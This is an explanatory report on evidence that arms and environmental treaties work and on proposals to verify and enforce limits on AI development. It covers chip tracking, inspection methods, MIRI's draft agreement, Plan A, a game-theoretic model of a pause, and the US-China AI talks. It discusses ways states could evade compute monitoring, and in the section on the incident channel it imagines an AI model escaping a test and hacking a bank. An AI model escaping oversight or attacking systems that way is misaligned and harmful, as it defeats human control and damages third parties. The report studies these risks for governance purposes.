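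The team also compared four treaty mechanisms meant to make states comply. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, showed any promise. Complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules made no measurable difference. These findings count against the hope that verification can replace trust between rivals, because verification consists largely of oversight and transparency.

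### Putting unlike treaties on one scale

A study of child labour counts children and a study of pollution counts tonnes, so the team had to convert the results before combining them. Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016), in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had planned to use the standardised mean difference. This is the gap between the average outcomes with and without a treaty, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the outcomes vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The finished review used Z-statistics instead:

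Z = estimated effect / standard error

The standard error is how far chance typically throws the estimate off. If Z is above 2 or below −2, chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

If joining a treaty improves some outcome by 0.2 standard deviations, a study with 50 observations of members and 50 of non-members would typically give a Z of 1, while a study with 200 of each would give a Z of 2. The effect is the same in both, so Z shows how clearly researchers could tell it from zero but is a poor measure of its size.

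The smaller study would also miss this effect about five times in six. A finding of "no measurable effect" can therefore mean that a treaty did nothing or that researchers had too little data. Pooling studies helps only when there are many of them, and there are few on security treaties. Poirier and Hoffman say that many treaties in the weaker fields have either not worked or been "insufficiently studied". Their review also left out treaties between only two countries, including most nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow.

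States choose which treaties to join, so researchers can overestimate or underestimate a treaty's effect. If only governments that never wanted a weapon sign a ban on it, the ban will look effective even if it changed nothing. A treaty may also look harmful without having made anything worse, if governments with the worst records sign it to improve their reputations.

This self-selection might also explain one of the review's odder results. Effects were largest when researchers measured them from the signing of a treaty. Hoffman reported for the campaign group Democracy Without Borders that they were much smaller when measured from ratification, and absent when measured from the date the treaty took legal force. The team infers that negotiations, through meetings, publicity and new habits of thought, change governments more than the law does later. But a government may also sign because it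 has already decided to change its policy.

### The Montreal Protocol

An average can hide individual treaties that worked. The usual example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs then common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Governments first agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, then tightened the limits as evidence of the damage grew. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and together they have phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances. In 2016 they extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs but are powerful greenhouse gases. Zaelke (2026), in *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice*, takes this record as proof that states can act quickly on some climate pollutants.

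Members of the Montreal Protocol generally may not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. Each new member shrank the outside market, which made staying out more expensive. Joining was therefore something like a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best choice only if enough others do it too. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and a fund that helped pay for new equipment.

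However, the trade penalty had little resistance to overcome. The United States, Canada and Sweden had begun to restrict CFC sprays in the 1970s, long before the protocol. DuPont, the largest producer, expected that it could sell the substitutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency calculated that cutting CFCs would bring Americans benefits worth many times the cost even if no other country joined. If that was right, cutting CFCs was the best choice for the United States whatever other countries did, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

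Some members still broke the rules. In the mid-1990s Russia said it would miss its deadline, and the other members responded mainly with money to close its factories. After 2012, emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, unexpectedly rose. Scientists used air monitors in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. They did not need China's permission to take the measurements, because the gas had drifted across the sea. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down.

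### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, covers a weapon that some states badly want. It recognises five nuclear powers, all of which had tested a bomb before 1967. The other members promise not to acquire one, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear plants. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea pulled out three years before its first test. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the American think tank CSIS, no state has built a bomb while subject to the treaty's inspections.

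Pessimists reply that the treaty attracted states that already did not want a bomb, and did not change what they did. Several governments dropped their programmes for domestic reasons or under pressure from an ally, and might have done so without a treaty. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* counts 13 earlier statistical studies of the treaty's effect. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

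In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the effect of joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) from the tendency of states that don't want nuclear weapons to join it. For each state in each year, they estimated how likely that state was to have ratified the treaty. They then matched members with non-members that had a similar estimated likelihood, such as two states that each had a 70% chance of being members in 1975 when only one of them was. If the estimate captures how much each government wanted a bomb, any later difference between the two probably comes from membership. In the matched sample, the chance that a state pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

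This is probably the best statistical evidence that a treaty has kept states from a powerful weapon, but it isn't conclusive. Fuhrmann and Lupu could match states only on what outsiders can observe, and a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it. If some states stayed out of the treaty because they secretly planned to build one, the treaty will look more effective than it was. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such hidden factors would have to be quite large to reverse their result. But few states have pursued nuclear weapons, so the figures in all such studies can shift if historians redate one or two programmes.

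Inspectors have missed nuclear work that states hid from them. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq, an NPT member, had a bomb design and enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon, and may have been less than a year from a test. Until then, the IAEA had mainly checked that states' declarations were correct. Since then, it has also tried to check that they are complete, and well over a hundred countries have accepted an additional protocol that strengthens its inspections. The agency still largely missed a Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

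An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, before inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did. But the inspectors' reports gave other governments a shared set of facts, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted tight limits on its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, even though the IAEA had confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran later began to exceed them. A state has less reason to comply if it expects sanctions to return whether or not it does.

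### Chemical and biological weapons

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons come closest to a controlled comparison. Each bans a whole class of weapons and includes nearly every state, but only the chemical treaty has inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from both treaties and three other security agreements, and concludes that verification is essential.

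The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, required members to declare their stocks and destroy them under inspection. They finished in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline, when the United States destroyed the last of the roughly 72,000 tonnes that members had declared. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of another at short notice, which the accused state cannot refuse, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years. Like the Montreal Protocol, the convention restricts trade with non-members. American chemical companies urged the Senate to ratify it partly because they risked losing exports if the United States stayed out.

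These figures cover only the stocks that states declared. Syria joined in 2013, gave up its declared weapons, and went on using chemical weapons in its civil war. The other members suspended Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia protected it with vetoes in the Security Council. The United States has since accused Russian forces of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia lost its seat on the convention's executive council, but in 2024 the organisation that runs the inspections called the evidence "insufficiently substantiated" and did not open an official investigation.

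The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, relies on states to report on themselves, and Wasil and colleagues found that its support unit had three full-time staff. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official custodians, but it also ran Biopreparat, a secret programme that employed more than 50,000 people and stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, some of it ready for use in intercontinental missiles. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Other governments were suspicious, but they had no right to inspect, and the Soviet Union could veto any Security Council investigation. The scale of the programme became clear only after two senior scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992.

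The biological treaty lacks inspectors partly because biological weapons are hard to inspect for. A large chemical arsenal fills bunkers, but the equipment that makes a vaccine can also make a weapon, in an ordinary-looking building. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that a cheating state could still hide work at sites it didn't have to declare. It also worried about companies' secrets. Comparing the biological and chemical treaties therefore can't show how much of the biological treaty's failure comes from its design and how much from the technology.

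The United States, unlike the Soviet Union, complied with the Biological Weapons Convention, but its compliance is weak evidence that the treaty had an effect. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, three years before the convention opened for signature.

### Nuclear arms control after New START

Wasil and colleagues also looked at how members of international agreements make decisions. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate their export controls on arms and sensitive goods, every decision requires consensus and there is no procedure for expelling a member. Russia has used its membership to obstruct updates to the lists of controlled goods. A treaty between two states avoids this kind of deadlock, but it may not survive a dispute between them.

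New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, took effect in 2011 and allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. The two countries had decades of practice at checking on each other. Under the first START treaty, each had kept inspectors at some of the other's sites around the clock, while New START relied on periodic visits and exchanges of data. Russia stopped the inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would still respect the limits, but neither could properly check that the other was doing so.

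New START expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a successor. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits during negotiations. Trump's secretary of state called for a new kind of arms control that would include China, which has long refused formal talks because its arsenal is much smaller. At the end of September, the Kremlin still called talks "long overdue" (The News International, *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?*, 2026).

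On 19 November 2026 the leaders of the United States, China and Russia, the three largest nuclear powers, met in Shenzhen. Their joint declaration, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It sets no limits or dates, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports Putin saying that it would not force countries to comply. The Arms Control Association calls the pledges useful but "woefully insufficient". It notes that the three countries, with Britain and France, have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. In early December 2026 there were still no negotiations, and no treaty capped the three countries' arsenals.

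The NPT is also under strain, partly because it commits the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament and other members say they have not done so. Its review conference in May 2026 deadlocked over Iran (Goodman 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). The 2015 and 2022 conferences had also each broken down over a single regional issue. Six months after the 2026 conference, members were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy (Khotcholava 2026, *The fault lines that persist six months on*).

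The end of New START will provide some evidence about whether it worked. The United States and Russia can both put more warheads on missiles they already have. If they do in the next few years, the treaty was probably limiting them. If they don't, perhaps neither wanted more warheads.

### Features of the treaties that worked

| Treaty | What members give up | How cheating comes to light | Who penalises cheats or outsiders | Result |
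|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Chemicals with good substitutes | Air samples, trade and production data | Members, through trade | About 98% phased out |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | A decisive weapon, though some states have an ally's protection | Inspections, spies, exiles | Powerful states, through sanctions or force | Nine nuclear states, far fewer than Kennedy feared |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | A weapon of limited use against a modern army | Inspections, investigations after attacks | Members, unless a great power objects | Declared stocks destroyed, some use since |
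| Biological Weapons Convention | A weapon that is hard to control | Defectors, accidents | Nobody reliably | Huge secret Soviet programme |

Both the cases and the statistics suggest that enforcement matters. The three more successful treaties all had some way to penalize states for cheating or staying out, though not always in the treaty itself. The Biological Weapons Convention had almost none.

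Wasil and colleagues call verification essential, while the 2022 review found no benefit from oversight or transparency. This apparent disagreement is partly due to these words covering very different things. Oversight of a human rights treaty often means that a committee reads governments' reports about themselves, while verification of an arms treaty can mean that inspectors count warheads. Dasdan's condition for a stable agreement suggests another explanation, since it implies that inspections and penalties achieve nothing without each other. A review that tests oversight separately from enforcement could easily miss the benefit of combining them.

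The review also found that treaties negotiated by fewer countries worked better, and that those negotiated by about five or fewer worked best. The cases give this only modest support. The United States and the Soviet Union largely settled the text of the NPT between themselves before offering it to other countries, but they did the same with the biological convention, which worked less well.

How much states must give up may matter more than any of these features. Members of the Montreal Protocol gave up something they could replace, and most members of the chemical convention gave up a weapon they hardly needed. Only the NPT required many states to forgo a weapon that might have been decisive for them. It had two unusual advantages. The superpowers worked together to restrain their own allies because China's first nuclear test in 1964 had alarmed them both, and neither superpower had to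 give up its own bombs. An agreement that had to restrain the strongest states would have neither advantage, since no one has the power to penalize them. New START was such an agreement, and when Russia stopped the inspections, the main penalty the United States could add under the treaty was to stop cooperating as well.

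## Could an agreement on advanced AI be checked and enforced?

In June 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan to put nuclear technology under international control. A new authority would control uranium from the mine onwards, run every dangerous nuclear plant, and inspect any country for secret ones. The United States would give up its bombs only once this system was working. Baruch also wanted to stop the great powers from vetoing punishment for countries that broke the rules.

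The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and agree on inspections later. Neither side gave way, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that researchers blame the failure on early Cold War hostility, worries about sovereignty, American secrecy and domestic politics. One study it reviews concludes that the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The suspicion was reasonable, because the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own work while the Americans still had bombs, and the Americans would have known how to build more even after giving them up. The Americans also had reason to dislike the order of steps the Soviets wanted, since a closed country could hide a weapons programme after they had disarmed.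 Better inspections might have eased the American fear of a hidden programme, but not the Soviet fear of permanent American dominance.

An AI agreement would raise the same question of who goes first. The leading country will want to keep its lead until it is sure the inspections work, and the trailing country will suspect that the agreement is meant to keep it behind.

### Chips and uranium

Most plans for checking an AI agreement treat advanced chips like fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Both are physical, expensive and hard to make. Chips are easier to control in one way, because many countries have uranium in the ground, while one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

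Other differences make chips harder to control. Uranium is radioactive, so detectors can help to find it, but chips emit no such signal. Inspectors can also measure how enriched uranium is, and reactor fuel is usually less than 5% uranium-235, while a bomb typically uses about 90%. There is no such test for a chip, because the same chip can answer customers' questions or train a dangerous model. Hatz also notes that nothing in the nuclear case resembles the release of a trained model. Anyone who obtains the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can copy them, and controls on chips can't get them back.

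Governments built the first nuclear weapons and had no commercial market for them, but private companies build most advanced AI and sell it across the economy. A limit on AI therefore costs these companies revenue and gives them a reason to lobby against it. Hiroshima showed everybody the danger of nuclear weapons, while no event has yet produced the same agreement about AI. Nuclear weapons have brought some governments prestige but also a strong stigma, whereas leadership in AI has so far brought mostly prestige, much as the space race did.

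Hatz reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI and found that the comparison can be useful even where it fails. For example, many of the works argue against simply copying the IAEA, because software changes quickly and is hard to monitor. This is one reason researchers turned to chips.

### How inspectors could check AI training

Compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI, is the most visible part of AI development. The largest AI supercomputers contain more than 100,000 chips and use as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Under an agreement to limit training, inspectors would need to locate the chips, compare them with government declarations, check what they are being used for, and look for hidden sites.

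New chips are the easiest to locate, because inspectors could count them as they leave a small number of factories. To find existing chips, inspectors could follow sales records and then use electricity data, satellite images and informers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute, so most of the search would begin with a few known owners. Public information would not be enough, since *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gathered public data on more than 500 systems and captured only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity.

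Chips could also help inspectors verify their location. If a trusted computer sends a chip a coded message and receives the correct reply within a millisecond, the chip must be within 150 kilometres of that computer, because no signal travels faster than light. The check fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to send the reply from another device.

Each government would declare its data centres and how many chips each one holds, and the other side's inspectors would check the declaration against factory records and what they found on site. A large data centre missing from the declaration would itself be a violation, so inspectors who found one wouldn't need to prove what its chips were doing.

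Checking what declared chips do is technically harder. Inspectors mainly need to distinguish training, which produces a new model, from inference, which runs an existing model for users. Machines training a large model together usually exchange enormous updates, while users' questions and the model's answers are mostly short text. One idea is therefore to limit the speed of the connections between machines. At 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes about 28 hours. But researchers are developing training methods that need less communication, so inspectors couldn't rely on this limit alone.

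Inspectors could also record the traffic into and out of the machines and re-run a random sample of the work to check that the results match. If they re-ran one job in a thousand, a cheat who disguised 3,000 pieces of training as customer requests would have about a 5% chance of escaping detection. A large training run would have to be cut into many more than 3,000 pieces for each to pass as a request.

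A computer that re-runs AI work to check compliance would see trade secrets and private conversations, and neither side would trust one that the other had built. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that needs no chip trusted by both sides. The design keeps the recording equipment very simple so that both sides can examine it, and evaluates the records on machines with no outside connection.

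Power use and heat would reveal a very large hidden site. To find smaller ones, inspectors would depend on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and the right to visit suspicious buildings at short notice. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also lists visits to AI developers, where inspectors could interview staff and read training records.

An agreement might still leave out much of military AI. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thinks that rules for individual mobile devices such as weapons would face severe political obstacles. A government that lets inspectors into its data centres may not let them examine its drones.

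### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, would stop the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. Its draft, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, puts the United States and China at the head of a coalition that tries to include every country. It measures a training run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic sums that a chip performs:

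- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval and inspectors monitor the run.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model freely.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download in 2025, took about four times as much training as they allow. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so they would rather set the limit too low than too high. People could keep using existing models.

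The agreement would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 running at 40% of that speed would need only 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold for monitoring, but about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold for the ban. A small hidden cluster could therefore break the monitoring rule easily but would struggle to break the ban.

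In principle, the draft covers every cluster above the limit. It sets no target such as 99% of the world's chips, because Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of chips outside monitoring, not their share. The treaty's section on chip use, *Article VII* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this arrangement to IAEA safeguards, which let a country use nuclear materials if inspectors can confirm that the purpose is peaceful.

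MIRI's proposed agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to check. Scher and colleagues think this ban could be enforced because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Inspectors would interview researchers, and governments would protect whistleblowers. Countries that refused to join or broke the rules would face export controls and sanctions, and as a last resort other states could act to disrupt their projects.

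Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the agreement the world would lose some of the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. They also say that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist, and they suggest starting with measures that build confidence.

### Plan A

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends slowing AI development instead of halting it for a long time. It presents its "Plan A" as a story about how the United States and China could delay superintelligence until 2040. In the story, the two governments reach a deal in 2029, continue to develop AI at a controlled pace, and pause in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts. They use those systems to work on alignment, the problem of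 making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, and move on to superintelligence in 2040.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a plan in which two countries would begin by declaring their compute and pausing all new training while they negotiate. They would then take joint control of the supply of new chips and move existing ones into data centres that both sides can inspect. A ceiling would limit how capable AI could be, and both countries would raise it at the same time.

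Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise a podcast interview in which Kokotajlo says an agreement on advanced AI should buy time, make AI research public, spread AI widely, and be reversible. To make it reversible, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, neither country could defend its new chips, so each would destroy them as it left, and both would return to roughly the compute they had before.

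Kokotajlo says about 99% of the compute that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, says the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty about how much compute could be hidden. The project's own estimate, quoted in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, is that a competent Chinese effort could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's compute, with 80% confidence.

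Smuggling gives some reason to doubt these figures. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. If the world had the equivalent of about 20 million, as Epoch's figures for Google imply, that was about 3% of the total. Many of the smuggled chips are probably in big data centres that China would have to declare, and the smugglers faced much weaker controls than Plan A proposes. But finding 99% of the world's chips would be very hard without the Chinese government's help.

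The equipment for checking an agreement would be cheap. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that it would initially cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. The larger drawbacks are slower progress and the loss of trade secrets that companies have paid to develop.

Plan A's authors put the chance that it or something like it happens at 5–20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the co-authors, reports an estimated chance of about 50% that the deal would break down or seriously weaken within ten years. Together, the estimates for adoption and survival imply only a 2.5–10% chance that governments adopt such a deal and keep it largely intact for a decade. These are personal judgements, but they come from people who have reason to hope the plan works.

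| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on AI | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP | A shared ceiling that rises over time |
| AI research | Banned if it leads towards superintelligence | Public |
| Compute to track | Every cluster above 16 H100s | About 99% |
| Length | Possibly decades | About 2029 to 2040, or longer if needed |
| Prospects, according to its authors | No political will yet | 5–20% |

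### How long a pause could last

During a pause in AI development, each country has to worry that the other will secretly resume. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models how much time a country would have to discover this and respond, and finds that this time shrinks as the pause goes on.

The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. If only the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six, because it initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas and has less left to copy as it gets closer. If both stop, the gap stays the same, but both keep adding chips. A follower that secretly restarts after one year would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that restarts after two years would catch up in 5.7 months.

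Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one country breaks the pause and isn't caught in time, it gets 3.2 and the country still pausing gets 0.6. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race. With monitoring, a country that catches its rival in time restarts its own programme, and both get 1.

Suppose that monitors detect secret programmes at a rate of m a month, and that the other country has w months to respond. The chance of catching a cheat in time is then 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating stops being worthwhile when

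m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / w, or about 0.383/w.

The 2.2 is a successful cheat's gain over racing, and the 1.5 is each country's gain over racing from a joint pause. Monitoring subtracts 27m from each country's payoff, and neither will accept a loss larger than the 1.5 it gains from the pause, so m can't be higher than 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only while w is at least 6.9 months. In the model, w stays that high until month 18.9 of the pause.

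| Months into the pause | Months to respond | Detection rate needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, monitoring good enough to deter cheating costs so much that both countries would do better to race and get 1.

A 32% chance of detecting cheating in time is enough to deter it, because a country that gets caught loses the benefits of the pause. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, so a government that wants to be safe would need much better monitoring.

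The pause could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but it could never start if monitoring cost twice as much. If both countries promised to do the same safety research, with inspectors to check it, cooperation would be more valuable and the pause would extend to month 25.5. More equal rivals would have less time, since a follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. At the original cost of monitoring, those rivals would reach no agreement.

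Gan chose these payoffs as an illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. The benefit of pausing also depends on a strong assumption that the first country to reach top-expert AI can end the danger from the other's programme. Under that assumption, a 24-month joint pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%, but without it the chance is still 79%.

The model also shows a problem with enforcement. The main penalty for cheating is that the other country starts racing again. Greater danger gives both countries more reason to pause, but if racing is dangerous enough, the other country would rather stay paused even if its rival cheats, so the threat to race doesn't deter a rival who knows this. With the risks that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, the threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can then last only until month 10.4.

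Plan A's pause would last five years, far longer than 18.9 months. The data centres in Mongolia and Canada partly address this problem, because a country that loses its new chips when the deal ends can't use them to race faster. They would not help against a cheat who secretly used the chips while the deal still appeared to hold. The researcher Tom Davidson criticises Plan A for allowing so much new compute, which he compares to dry tinder. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests a version that limits the number of chips instead. In Gan's model, the time to respond would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing.

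### Objections

A limit on compute gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today could be matched with 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. MIRI would therefore restrict research. Plan A would slow algorithmic progress through regulation and get most improvements from using more chips, since chips are harder to steal than ideas.

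Some readers replied to the AI Futures Project that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to run superintelligence on modest hardware. Kokotajlo answered that a ban on sharing ideas would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to a stricter plan. Another commenter pointed out that secrecy might not preserve the agreement either, because if the American and Chinese governments both had such an algorithm, each could run it without the other knowing. None of these plans deals well with such a sudden breakthrough, and they work best if progress still requires a lot of compute.

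Secret projects are the other obvious way around the limits. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates a risk of around 20% that one overtakes the deal or is about to. Public research adds to this risk, and the same piece estimates that 38% of all progress would leak to secret projects in a usable form. But a project with 0.5% of the world's compute would probably fall far behind. Spreading the work over ordinary computers wouldn't help much at present. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest distributed training run has reached about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that used specialised AI chips.

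Many people doubt that the United States and China could trust each other enough for an agreement. Alexander says that the deal would have to work even if each side expected the other to cheat. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that the two countries would still have to trust the first declarations, the equipment, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. He adds that many of the systems Plan A needs don't exist yet. This is true, but a government can trust a measuring device that its own engineers have examined much more easily than it can trust a rival's intentions. Friedman's stronger point is that inspections can't give a government a reason to stay in the agreement when its leaders or its relative power change. Plan A's own breakdown estimate seems largely consistent with this point.

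Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has argued for tight controls on chip exports to keep the United States ahead. An American official who expects China to cheat may find this safer than sharing control. Chinese officials also have reasons to distrust the United States, including its withdrawal from the Iran deal while Iran was complying. Alexander thinks China would accept Plan A because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. But the United States would give up its lead, so it has reason to refuse unless it thinks the race is more dangerous than a tie.

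Delay would hurt anyone who would have benefited from better AI, such as a patient with a disease it might help cure. MIRI's draft would allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars, and Kokotajlo thinks that over the next 20 years even today's AI would change the world as much as the internet did. Plan A claims to avoid most of the harm from delay, because it expects expert-level AI by the mid-2030s and growth so rapid that only 8% of Americans still need to do paid work. Most economists expect nothing like this. If they are right, Plan A would sacrifice fewer benefits than it assumes, but there would also be less need for it.

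The governments enforcing an agreement might become dangerous. MIRI's draft would give the United States and China joint control of an executive council, and governments would monitor training and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could misuse these powers, but answer that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control superintelligence. This compares their plan with the worst alternative, when ordinary national regulation might avoid both dangers. Plan A has no global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others watched, and public research would help dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

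Alexander argues that chip rules wouldn't require anyone to monitor personal computers, because training one leading model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. But this may change if algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. They would rather restrict thousands or tens of thousands of researchers than inspect everyone's laptop.

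## What have rival states and companies agreed on AI so far?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to open a channel for messages about AI incidents, but they had not agreed on what either must report. Neither the two governments nor the leading AI companies had agreed on a limit that their rivals could check. Agreements on AI vary a lot in strength. Talk commits the parties only to exchanging views. A norm is a shared statement about how to behave, usually too general for anyone to prove a breach. A commitment is a promise specific enough to break, and a verified limit is a commitment that the other parties can check.

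### The Washington summit

When President Xi Jinping visited President Trump in Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Each government then published its own list of the visit's results. AI is the seventh of eight items in the list from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

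The American version is nearly the same, but it calls the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use this name, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The Trump administration applies the name to all AI, so the dialogue is not specifically about systems that far exceed the best humans. The dates also differ slightly, with the White House promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese ministry "in November 2026".

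Neither list is a treaty, and nothing in them on AI is legally binding. The most practical item is the incident channel, but neither government has said what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Suppose an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank. The channel would be most useful if the Americans reported this before the bank noticed, but they have not promised to. EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, points out that public statements also don't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

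The governments also want different things from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control". Two days after the summit lists came out, a Chinese spokesman said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that talks with the United States should run alongside it (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). In October the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). China has less to lose from such rules because it is behind the United States in AI.

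In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the talks, gave the fullest account of what they might cover. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in command. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

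### Did the dialogue meet by November?

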